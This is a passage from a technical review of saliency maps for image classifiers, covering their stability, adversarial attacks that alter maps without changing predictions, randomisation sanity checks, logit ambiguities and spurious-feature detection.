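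The results on stylised images are weaker evidence, because each network was tested only on images it had already classified correctly. The strongly robust network had fewer of these, and they were probably easier. Of all Caltech-256 test images, the standard network classified about 14.0% correctly in both their original and stylised forms, and the robust network about 13.1%. By the same measure, the robust network still does better on Tiny ImageNet, at about 10.2% against 5.2%. The network with the smaller budget also did better on stylised Caltech-256 images than the more robust one, so the benefit doesn't simply grow with robustness.

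Zhang and Zhu also computed SmoothGrad maps for the altered images. On stylised photographs, the robust networks' maps still followed the original object, while the standard networks' maps did not. This comparison links the maps to the networks' behaviour more closely than accuracy alone does, though it was made by eye. The accuracies describe a network's general preferences and can't establish that the bright pixels in a particular map determined the prediction for that image.

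"Shape" may also be too specific a term for what robust networks use. Shuffling patches adds artificial edges where they meet, and a network sensitive to edges could fail because of them. When Zhang and Zhu instead lowered the saturation, which fades the whole image towards grey, the robust networks had little or no advantage on Caltech-256. They also filtered the images by spatial frequency, which separates broad structure from fine detail. With only broad structure left, the robust network still recognised 71.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with about 15% for the standard and undertrained networks. With only fine detail left, it recognised 3.6%, compared with about 17% for the other two. Outlines survive blurring better than most textures, so a preference for coarse, high-contrast structure would explain much of the apparent preference for shape.

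## How stable the maps are

A saliency map is hard to rely on if it changes a lot when the image barely changes. Suppose a doctor takes a second X-ray a moment after the first and gets the same diagnosis from the network, but the highlight has moved to the other lung. The maps then don't clearly show the doctor where to look.

Researchers test the stability of saliency maps in three ways. They can add a little random noise to an image and compare the maps before and after, which measures input-side stability. They can compare the change in the map with the change in the network's output, which measures output-side stability. They can also search for the adversarial perturbation that changes the map most while leaving the predicted class the same. Adversarial training rewards only steady predictions, so it does not necessarily improve stability on any of these tests.

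### Input-side and output-side stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the first formal measure of input-side stability for maps of single predictions. With $M(x)$ for the map of image $x$, it is the largest value of

$$\frac{\|M(x) - M(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

over nearby images $x'$ with the same predicted class. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that this assumes the network treats similar images alike. In a small network they trained, some slightly perturbed points kept their class although their values in the hidden layer had moved close to those of the other class. A faithful map should change in such a case. They therefore proposed several measures relative to the network's behaviour, including Relative Output Stability (ROS), the largest value of

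$$\frac{\left\| \dfrac{M(x) - M(x')}{M(x)} \right\|}{\max\big(\|S(x) - S(x')\|,\; \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

where $S$ is the vector of logits. The numerator divides each pixel's change by that pixel's own score, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable map. If noise changes a map from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) and the logits by 0.5, both scores change by 10%, the numerator is 0.14 and the ratio is 0.28.

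### Curvature

Bhusal and colleagues derive a limit on how much a gradient map can change for a network with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth function. The gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\, w$. Write $s = w \cdot x$ and $s' = w \cdot x'$. By the mean-value theorem, $H'(s') - H'(s)$ equals $H''(\xi)(s' - s)$ for some ξ between $s$ and $s'$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|s' - s|$ is at most $\|w\|\,\|x' - x\|$. Together these give

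$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| = |H''(\xi)|\,|s' - s|\,\|w\| \;\le\; \sup_z |H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x' - x\|$$

The change in the map is therefore at most the largest absolute second derivative of $H$ times the squared length of the weights times the size of the change in the image. For example, the softplus function $H(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$, a smooth version of the ReLU, has a second derivative that never exceeds ¼. If the weights are (3, 4), their length is 5, and the map can change by at most 6.25 per unit of change in the image, or 0.0625 for a perturbation of length 0.01.

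Integrated Gradients with baseline $u$ has a similar limit:

$$\Big( \sup_z |H'(z)|\,\|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2} \sup_z |H''(z)|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x - u\| \Big)\, \|x' - x\|$$

The slope of $H$ appears because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, which the perturbation also changes. The factor of ½ appears because the perturbation moves the points on the line from the baseline to the image, on average, half as far as the image itself.

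For plain gradients, this argument doesn't explain the kind of instability that people see. Every gradient map of a single-layer network is a multiple of $w$, so a perturbation can make the map brighter or darker but can't change which pixels stand out. Once software rescales the maps for display, they all look the same.

A highlight can move only if the network has a hidden layer. For example, $f(x) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ gives the larger of two pixel values. At the image (1.01, 1.00) its gradient is (1, 0), and at (1.00, 1.01) it is (0, 1). Changing each pixel by 0.01 moves the whole map from one pixel to the other, while the output stays at 1.01.

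Curvature still matters in deeper networks. As Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, point out, a small perturbation δ changes the gradient of any smooth network by about $\mathcal{H}\delta$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, prove a bound for deep networks with the softplus function $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$ in place of ReLUs. They consider two images with the same output and scale each gradient to length 1, giving $n(x)$, so that only its direction counts:

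$$\|n(x') - n(x)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(x, x')$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface on which the output is constant, $d$ is the distance between the images along that surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. With many layers, the bound still depends on curvature, but it no longer has the simple factor $\|w\|^2$. If the surface bends strongly, $d$ can be much longer than the straight line between two similar images. The softplus approaches the ReLU only as β goes to infinity, where the bound becomes infinite too. So neither bound guarantees anything for an ordinary ReLU network, and neither proves that adversarial training makes maps more stable.

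### Measurements on three datasets

Bhusal and colleagues therefore measured stability directly. They trained three versions of a convolutional network on each of Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette: a standard one, a robust one, and a robust one with an added block that smooths its feature maps. They averaged the map scores over 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly. Each cell below gives the scores for the standard model, the robust model and the robust model with smoothing, in that order.

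| Measure | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
| Accuracy, attacked (%) | 9.5 / 67.7 / 66.8 | 4.8 / 54.3 / 53.9 | 1.6 / 12.2 / 13.5 |
| Gini index, plain gradient | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Gini index, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 |
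| ROS, plain gradient (lower is better) | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |
| ROS, Integrated Gradients (lower is better) | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

To measure how stable the maps are when the input changes, they added Gaussian noise that left the prediction unchanged, then compared the maps from before and after using structural similarity. This measure compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and equals 1 for identical maps. On all three datasets, the standard model's maps changed most. The robust model's maps changed less, and the smoothed model's maps changed least, especially on ImageNette and with stronger noise.

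However, adversarial training worsened output-side stability, raising ROS in all six comparisons. Bhusal and colleagues call this a trade-off because the maps become sparser and resist noise better, but change more relative to changes in the logits.

For plain gradients on CIFAR-10, the Gini index rose considerably, while ROS rose only about 9%, from 2.33 to 2.55. Agarwal and colleagues plotted the logarithm of ROS. If the values here are also natural logarithms, the underlying ratio rose by about 25% on CIFAR-10 and roughly eightfold on FMNIST.

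On ImageNette, adversarial training hardly changed the Gini index and ROS of plain gradients. But the trained model was a poor example of a robust model. Its training budget was only 1/255 and each attack step was 2/255, so a single step could overshoot the budget. The model lost 25 percentage points of ordinary accuracy and still classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly. These results therefore provide little evidence of how successful adversarial training would affect maps of larger photographs.

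Part of the increase in ROS may come from its formula. Suppose a robust model's map changes from (1, 0.01) to (1, 0.02). A viewer would not notice the change, but the dim pixel has doubled, so the numerator is 1, seven times as large as for the map that changed from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9). Sparse maps have many such dim pixels. A robust model's logits also tend to change less under the same noise, which makes the denominator smaller and the ratio larger. Structural similarity may instead be higher for sparse maps, because two mostly dark maps look alike. Some of the trade-off could therefore arise because sparsity affects the two formulas differently. Dividing the length of the total change by the length of the whole map would show how much of the trade-off remains.

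### Smoothing the feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues suspected that small, rapid fluctuations in the network's early feature maps make the gradient unstable. Their remedy is a block placed after the first convolutional or residual block:

$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1 \times 1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

$G_\sigma$ blurs each feature map in $A$ with a fixed 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, which spreads an isolated high value over its neighbours. The 1 × 1 convolution then mixes the blurred maps at each position using learned weights. Adding the original $A$ back keeps fine detail available. The block stays in place after training, as part of the network that makes the predictions.

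The block preserved nearly all the sparsity and robustness. For plain gradients, it undid about two thirds of the rise in ROS on FMNIST and about four fifths on ImageNette, but only 0.01 of the 0.22 rise on CIFAR-10. It did not bring ROS back to the standard model's level in any of the six comparisons. On ImageNette, it also lowered accuracy by another four percentage points.

The block's position seems to matter. On CIFAR-10, ROS for plain gradients was 0.21 above the standard model's with the block in first position, 0.23 in second and 0.24 in third. Adversarial training without smoothing had raised it by 0.22, so the block made the increase smaller only in first position. These differences are tiny and may be due to chance, since maps can change noticeably with the random seed alone, as Margeloiu and colleagues saw in skin-lesion networks.

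Comparing two similar filters gives some idea of how large the chance variation is. Bhusal and colleagues also tried a mean filter, which weights all nine positions equally. By their formula for its width, the Gaussian filter weights the centre less than 5% more than a corner, so the two filters should behave almost identically. The table compares the results for networks trained with each filter and shows the difference alongside the rise in ROS due to adversarial training.

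| ROS | Gaussian filter | Mean filter | Difference | Rise due to adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, plain gradient | 11.77 | 12.16 | 0.39 | 2.09 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 2.54 | 2.59 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| ImageNette, plain gradient | 2.77 | 2.52 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| FMNIST, Integrated Gradients | 8.56 | 10.18 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 4.16 | 4.60 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
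| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 5.59 | 5.03 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

(The paper gives the Gaussian value for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, and there is a smaller mismatch for ImageNette.)

If the filters are this similar, the loss of output-side stability is convincing for plain gradients on FMNIST, plausible on CIFAR-10 and unproven on ImageNette. With Integrated Gradients, only the rise on FMNIST is larger than the difference between the filters, and not by much. Repeating each training run with several seeds would settle this.

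Bhusal and colleagues also scored the faithfulness of the maps with ROAD, where higher is better:

| ROAD score | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, plain gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| FMNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette, plain gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
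| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Faithfulness changed little for plain gradients, except with smoothing on ImageNette. For Integrated Gradients, adversarial training raised the ROAD score by 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette but not on FMNIST. The networks may differ in confidence and in how they react to altered images, so these comparisons have the same weakness as the Deletion test.

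### What 65 students thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also showed their maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student saw plain gradient maps of ten images from FMNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, with three maps per image, one from each version of the network. The maps came in random order without the model's name. Students rated how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and that it made them trust the classification. At the end they saw the three maps of an image side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

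| | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, mean rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust, mean rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement in the ratings, about one point on each scale. Smoothing added 0.34 to the sufficiency rating and only 0.06 to the trust rating, though the smoothed maps clearly won the direct comparison. Students commented that the standard maps were too noisy and that the robust ones were sharper but missing parts of the object's structure. Even the best maps scored only slightly above 3, the neutral point.

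The reported p-values are all below 10⁻¹⁰, but the ratings come from just 20 images, and ratings of the same image or by the same person aren't independent. The number of ratings used in the tests is also unclear. If every student had rated every map, the published means and standard deviations would give F statistics above 600 in a one-way analysis of variance, but the paper reports values of about 200.

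The more important limitation is that the students only gave opinions of the maps. They did not have to predict when the model would be wrong or tell a good model from a bad one. A map that makes people trust a classification is helpful only if the classification is right, and the study can't show whether trust rose more for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

### Attacks on the map

Ghorbani and colleagues used a harsher test than random noise, searching for perturbations that change the map as much as possible. Their attack works like PGD, except that each step follows the gradient of a measure of how much the map has changed. It then keeps the image whose map changed most without a change in the predicted class. The gradient of a ReLU network's map is zero almost everywhere, because ReLUs have no curvature except at their kinks. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed the steps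 with a softplus version of the network and tested the resulting images on the original.

One version of the attack lowers the scores of the brightest pixels, another shifts the map's centre of mass, and a third moves the highlight to a chosen region. In a photograph of a lorry, the third version moved the highlight to a cloud above the lorry, which the network still recognised. On 512 ImageNet photographs, the first two versions changed the ranking of pixels far more than random noise did. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to fool.

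Even random changes of ±8 to pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 255, left the original and new maps with fewer than 30% of their 1,000 brightest pixels in common. This figure exaggerates the visible change, though. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise changed which pixels were brightest within small areas but hardly affected the overall shape of the maps.

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made the map look like any picture they liked. Given a target map $M^t$, they used gradient descent to find an image $x'$ close to the original $x$ that minimises

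$$\|M(x') - M^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

The first term makes the map resemble the target, and the second keeps all the class probabilities close to their original values. A photograph of a dog could be given the map of a cat, and in one case the map showed a sentence stating that it had been manipulated. The experiments covered six saliency methods on a standard VGG-16 network, with 100 ImageNet photographs for each method. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

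An attacker can change the saliency map without changing the output because keeping the output constant is only one constraint, while an image has thousands of values to change. The attacker can move along the surface of constant output to a point where the gradient, and therefore a gradient-based map, is different. For a CIFAR-10 network, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes the map fastest can be nearly perpendicular to the one that changes the prediction fastest.

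An altered map isn't necessarily wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that each of the two maps correctly shows what the network is sensitive to at its own image. The network itself is fragile, because its sensitivities change abruptly between two images that people can't tell apart. Changing how it is trained is therefore a sensible place to look for a remedy.

### Training for stable maps

Ordinary adversarial training makes saliency maps only somewhat more stable. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, attacked the gradient maps of two small MNIST networks and measured what share of the brightest quarter of pixels stayed in the brightest quarter. The overlap was 57.3% for the standard network and 58.5% for the adversarially trained one, although the adversarially trained network's maps looked better. Chance would give 25%. The attack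 had an ℓ2 length of 10 standard deviations of pixel intensity, or about 3 when intensities are scaled from 0 to 1. This is twice the limit in Tsipras and colleagues' MNIST experiments, so the attack may have been too large for the training to protect against.

To train for stability directly, Levine and colleagues attacked the map during training and penalised the change:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, \|M(x) - M(\tilde{x})\|^2$$

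where $\tilde{x}$ is the perturbed image. The overlap under the same attack rose above 80%, accuracy fell only slightly, and the maps of unperturbed images became clearer as well.

Adversarial training stabilized the maps more on other datasets. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) compares four kinds of training on Fashion-MNIST and a set of German traffic signs. One is the method from *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), which trains networks to produce stable Integrated Gradients maps. The overlap is again the share of the brightest pixels that stay among the brightest after an attack on the map.

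| Training | Fashion-MNIST, overlap | Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under ordinary attack | Traffic signs, overlap | Traffic signs, accuracy under ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.01% | 0.01% | 54.16% | 21.05% |
| Adversarial training | 46.12% | 73.01% | 68.85% | 83.24% |
| *Robust Attribution Regularization* | 72.08% | 70.26% | 74.04% | 77.12% |
| *Enhanced Regularizers* | 81.50% | 71.61% | 77.15% | 82.33% |

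The methods in the last three rows protect the prediction about equally well, but differ widely in how well they protect the map, most of all on Fashion-MNIST. So a robust prediction doesn't reliably indicate a robust map. A robust map doesn't imply a robust prediction either, since a linear classifier has the same map for every image even if it is easy to fool.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, reach a similar conclusion on CIFAR-10. They varied the strength of TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises disagreement between the predictions for an image and its attacked copy. They then tried to make one image's map resemble another's. The maps of the more robust networks stayed farther from their targets, mainly because they had started farther away. The attack removed about 40% of the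 initial distance for the standard network and 36% to 38% for the robust ones, a slight improvement. They also used a new training penalty to make maps less resistant to attack, and the predictions remained as robust as before.

Training for stable maps takes a lot of computation, because finding the worst perturbation of a gradient usually requires second derivatives. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) identifies this computation as an obstacle even to measuring such robustness. Smoothing the map without retraining the network takes less. Dombrowski and colleagues do this by computing the map with softplus functions in place of the ReLUs, at a β of about 1. In the example of the larger of two pixels, the map at (1.01, 1.00) is then about (0.502, 0.498), and swapping the pixel values swaps these scores, so the highlight no longer jumps. However,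 the smoothed map is somewhat less faithful to the original network, because it splits the credit almost equally between the pixels, although the network's output depends only on the larger one.

None of these methods guarantees that a stronger attack won't succeed. Levine and colleagues offer a guarantee for a variant of SmoothGrad. For each noisy copy of the image, it sets the brightest pixels, for instance the top 10%, to 1 and all others to 0, and then averages the results. A pixel's score is thus the share of noisy copies in which it ranks near the top. If the noise has standard deviation σ, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length up to ρ can lift a pixel with score $b$ above one with score $a$, provided that

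$$\Phi\Big( \Phi^{-1}(a) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma} \Big) \ge b$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, a pixel that scores 0.80 is certain to stay ahead of every pixel that scores 0.70 or less. In practice the gap has to be wider, because the scores are estimates. With 8,192 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph, the limit drops from about 0.70 to 0.64. The perturbations it covers are also very small: spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, a length of 0.03 changes each value by less than 0.0001.

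## What a clear map does not show

Adversarial training changes the network, so the clear map describes a different model from the one that produced the noisy map. If a hospital wants to know why its classifier called a tumour malignant, it could train a robust classifier and look at that classifier's map. The map would show what the robust classifier responds to, but the hospital's original classifier may have responded to something else.

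### A map of another model

Standard and robust models often classify the same photograph differently. In the comparison by Nourelahi and colleagues, the standard ResNet-50 was 19.9 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than the robust one. On at least that share of the photographs, the standard model was right and the robust one was wrong, so the robust model's map explains a mistake that the standard model didn't make. The loss of accuracy ranged from 11 percentage points for DenseNet-161 to 21 for MobileNet-v2. The two AdvProp networks lost no accuracy, but their gradient maps tended to be noisier than the robust model's.

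Two models can also predict the same class from different features. Zhang and Zhu's robust networks classified images far better than standard ones when only outlines remained, so a map that follows an outline may correctly show what a robust network relies on but misrepresent a standard one.

Replacing the model with a robust one is reasonable if the robust model will also make the predictions and is accurate enough for the job, as Han and colleagues' networks with dual batch normalisation may be. It is also reasonable if the aim is to learn about the data, as when McClure and colleagues looked for brain regions that distinguish mental tasks. It is a poor way to audit a model already in use or to investigate a particular mistake, because the new model may not make that mistake.

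One experiment seems to support using a saliency map from another model. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) tested a standard ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 on images in which they had set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value. They chose these pixels using either the network's own gradients or those of other networks. The standard network stayed more accurate when the gradients came from a network trained with a gradient penalty than when they were its own.

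However, a map can score well on this test just by leaving the object intact. A hand-drawn outline of the object would probably also do well, although it contains no information about the network. The borrowed gradients may therefore locate the object more accurately without telling us more about the standard model.

Retraining alone can change which pixels a network relies on. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are nearly always equal. One network may rely on the first and another, equally accurate, on the second, so a faithful ranking of the pixels has to differ between the two networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable across retraining. Its worked examples are decision trees and sparse linear models, but neighbouring pixels are usually correlated too.

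### Maps that survive randomisation

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the trained model at all. One of them, the parameter-randomisation test, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compares the new map with the original after each step. A map that stays the same can't be describing what the network has learned.

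When the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, were randomised in 17 steps, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as they should. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when no learned weights were left. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores were soon unrelated to the original ones, which a viewer who sees only absolute values wouldn't notice.

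The second test trains networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on their training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class, and Integrated Gradients still showed the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

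Even an untrained network can produce a map that follows edges. Take a row of pixels with brightness 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 that continues evenly on both sides. At each pixel, a random filter multiplies the left neighbour by −1, the pixel itself by 0.5 and the right neighbour by 1, and the network adds up the ReLUs of the results. The filter gives 1.5 in the bright part and 0.5 in the dark part. At the two pixels next to the edge it gives −0.5 and −1.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. The gradient for the eight pixels is then

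$$0.5,\; 0.5,\; 1.5,\; 1,\; -1,\; -0.5,\; 0.5,\; 0.5$$

The map's largest absolute values lie at the edge, though the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same effect for photographs and show that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A person who sees the edges of a bird in a map can easily take them as the reason the network answered "bird".

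Plain gradients pass both randomisation tests, so when a robust model's plain gradient looks like the image, the resemblance probably comes from the learned weights and not just from the method. The same can't be assumed for Integrated Gradients, because some of the resemblance comes from multiplying by the pixel values. Passing the tests shows that a map depends on the weights, but the map could still mark the wrong pixels.

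Failing a sanity check isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the results depend on the images used. If a picture contains only one object, a correct map and an edge detector both mark it, so the two may look alike. The paper therefore uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation marked the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. It passed the modified test, as did the plain gradient.

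### What the logits share

A map of a logit can also contain structure that has no effect on the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{\exp\big(S_c(x) + g(x)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(S_k(x) + g(x)\big)} = \frac{e^{g(x)} \exp S_c(x)}{e^{g(x)} \sum_k \exp S_k(x)} = p_c(x)$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the image to every logit $S_c$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes each logit's map from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, it can change the map for a given image in any way. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

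It is even possible to make the map a copy of the photograph. The function $g(x) = \frac{K}{2}\|x\|^2$ has the gradient $Kx$, which is the image itself multiplied by $K$. Suppose the image has two pixels, (0.3, 0.4), the logit for a cat is $2x_1$ and the logit for a dog is $x_1$, so the second pixel plays no part in the classification. With K = 10:

| | Original network | After adding g |
|---|---|---|
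| Logits for cat and dog | 0.60 and 0.30 | 1.85 and 1.55 |
| Probability of cat | 57% | 57% |
| Map of the cat logit | (2, 0) | (5, 4) |
| Map of the dog logit | (1, 0) | (4, 4) |
| Cat map minus dog map | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient of the loss, if cat is correct | (−0.43, 0) | (−0.43, 0) |

The second pixel now has a high score in both maps, although it still has no influence on the probabilities. With K = 100, the cat map is (32, 40), which is almost proportional to the image. The map's alignment, as Etmann and colleagues define it, is close to the maximum, yet the classifier behaves exactly as before.

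Adversarial training doesn't remove this ambiguity. The adversarial loss depends on the probabilities at the image and at the perturbed images around it, and adding $g$ changes none of them. Two networks can therefore have the same accuracy and the same robustness at every budget but entirely different logit maps. Weight decay or the network's architecture may favour some shared terms over others, but the adversarial loss doesn't. A penalty on the logit's own gradient, such as the one Noack and colleagues used, does restrict the shared term.

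*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. An alteration to the network left all the probabilities unchanged, but heatmaps computed from the logits then tended to look the same for every class. In one example, the logit heatmap kept highlighting the upper left corner of the picture, while the probability heatmaps still highlighted lines drawn on the grass. Nielsen and colleagues list implementation invariance among the requirements for a saliency method, meaning that two networks computing the same function should get the same map. Logit maps fail this requirement if the function that matters is the one from images to probabilities.

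Maps of the difference between two logits escape the problem, because the shared term cancels. So do maps of the loss, such as those of Tsipras and colleagues, and maps of the probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) compared maps of the probability with maps of its logarithm, mostly for variants of Grad-CAM, and found little visible difference. For plain gradients there can't be any once software has rescaled the maps, because

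$$\nabla p_c = p_c\, \nabla \log p_c$$

and $p_c$ is a single number that multiplies the whole map.

The shared term alone does not explain why robust models have clearer maps. Tsipras and colleagues saw recognisable objects in loss gradients, and Shah and colleagues found the same advantage for robust models with either kind of gradient. But the shared term could still account for some of the clarity in any one logit map.

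Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the shared term $g$ might describe how typical an image is. If $\exp S_c(x)$ stands for the relative probability of finding image $x$ together with class $c$, then adding $g$ makes some images more probable than others without changing how probable each class is for a given image. Their experiments fit this reading. They started from random inputs, raised a chosen logit step by step, and used a separately trained classifier to identify the resulting images. It recognised 59.47% of those from the standard network and 80.07% of those from a network with a gradient penalty. A classifier therefore seems to learn something about what images look like when trained with a gradient penalty, and its logit maps may show that knowledge as well as the reasons for a classification. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that adversarial training is related, but did not test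 this.

When a network is confident and correct, the loss and its gradient are both nearly zero, so small disturbances left over from training can dominate a map of the loss gradient. The difference between two logits doesn't shrink in this way. Very fine ripples can affect either kind of map. If a ripple $a \sin(mx)$ with $a = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$ is added to the loss, the loss changes by at most 0.001 for any image, attacked or not, but its derivative with respect to the pixel value $x$ can change by as much as 10. A low adversarial loss therefore doesn't guarantee a meaningful gradient, although a trained network doesn't necessarily contain such ripples.

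### Spurious features

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. A typical example is a hospital's tag on an X-ray, which can predict disease if that hospital treats sicker patients. Many people use saliency maps to look for such features. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether the maps reveal them to someone who doesn't already know what to look for.

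They planted one of three spurious features in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To check that a network really depended on the feature, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many it then assigned to the chosen class. They called a network spurious if the share was above 85% and normal if it was below 10% for every feature and class. They then compared maps from the two kinds of network:

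| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Spurious network's map of an image with the feature, against the feature's true location | Whether the map finds a feature that the user already suspects |
| Spurious and normal networks' maps of an image without the feature | Whether ordinary images give any warning |
| Spurious and normal networks' maps of an image with the feature | Whether the map raises false alarms |

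The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation could find the tag and the stripes in images that contained them, but were less effective for the blurred background. On ordinary images, they didn't show conclusively that the network relied on any of these features. They also tended to mark a feature even when the network didn't rely on it, which may be partly because even untrained filters respond to sharp edges.

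Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, including SmoothGrad maps. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for use. Without a hint about possible spurious features, none of the explanations helped people recognise the unreliable models. With a hint, the only explanation that helped was concept activation, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user named in advance, and it helped only for visible features.

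These networks had ordinary training, so the results don't settle whether a robust model's maps would do better. They might do worse for one kind of inspection. In Shah and colleagues' example with ten numbers, the linear classifier's map marked every position where the label could appear, while the robust function's map marked only the position where it did appear. Suppose one of those positions were the corner where a hospital tag sometimes appears. On an X-ray without a tag, the linear classifier's map would still mark that corner, but the robust function's map would not. A cleaner map may therefore hide a dependence on a spurious feature that a messier map would reveal, at least on images where the feature is absent.

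Some spurious features have no specific location. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the whole image. Even a map that marks the right place doesn't show which property of that place the network uses. If a skin-lesion map highlights the lesion, the network may be responding to its colour, texture or border, and a dermatologist would want to know which. The hairs highlighted in some of Margeloiu and colleagues' maps were easier to interpret, because hair is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

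### Reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that robust models rely more on the background than standard models do, especially after training with ℓ2 attacks. The maps of robust models suggest the opposite, because they highlight the object more than those of standard models do.

Their explanation starts with linear regression. The model predicts a number $y$ from core features, which determine it apart from some noise, and spurious features, which only vary along with the core ones. Let $\theta$ be the weights and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the prediction error without an attack. If the features and the noise are Gaussian, their Theorem 1 is equivalent to

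$$\text{adversarial loss} = \sigma^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_* + \varepsilon^2 \|\theta\|_*^2$$

where $\|\theta\|_*$ is the dual norm that also appears in the account of sparse maps. Suppose there is one core feature with a standard deviation of 1, and one spurious feature that equals the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The noise in $y$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. The table compares a model that uses only the core feature with one that uses the average of both, for ε = 0.5:

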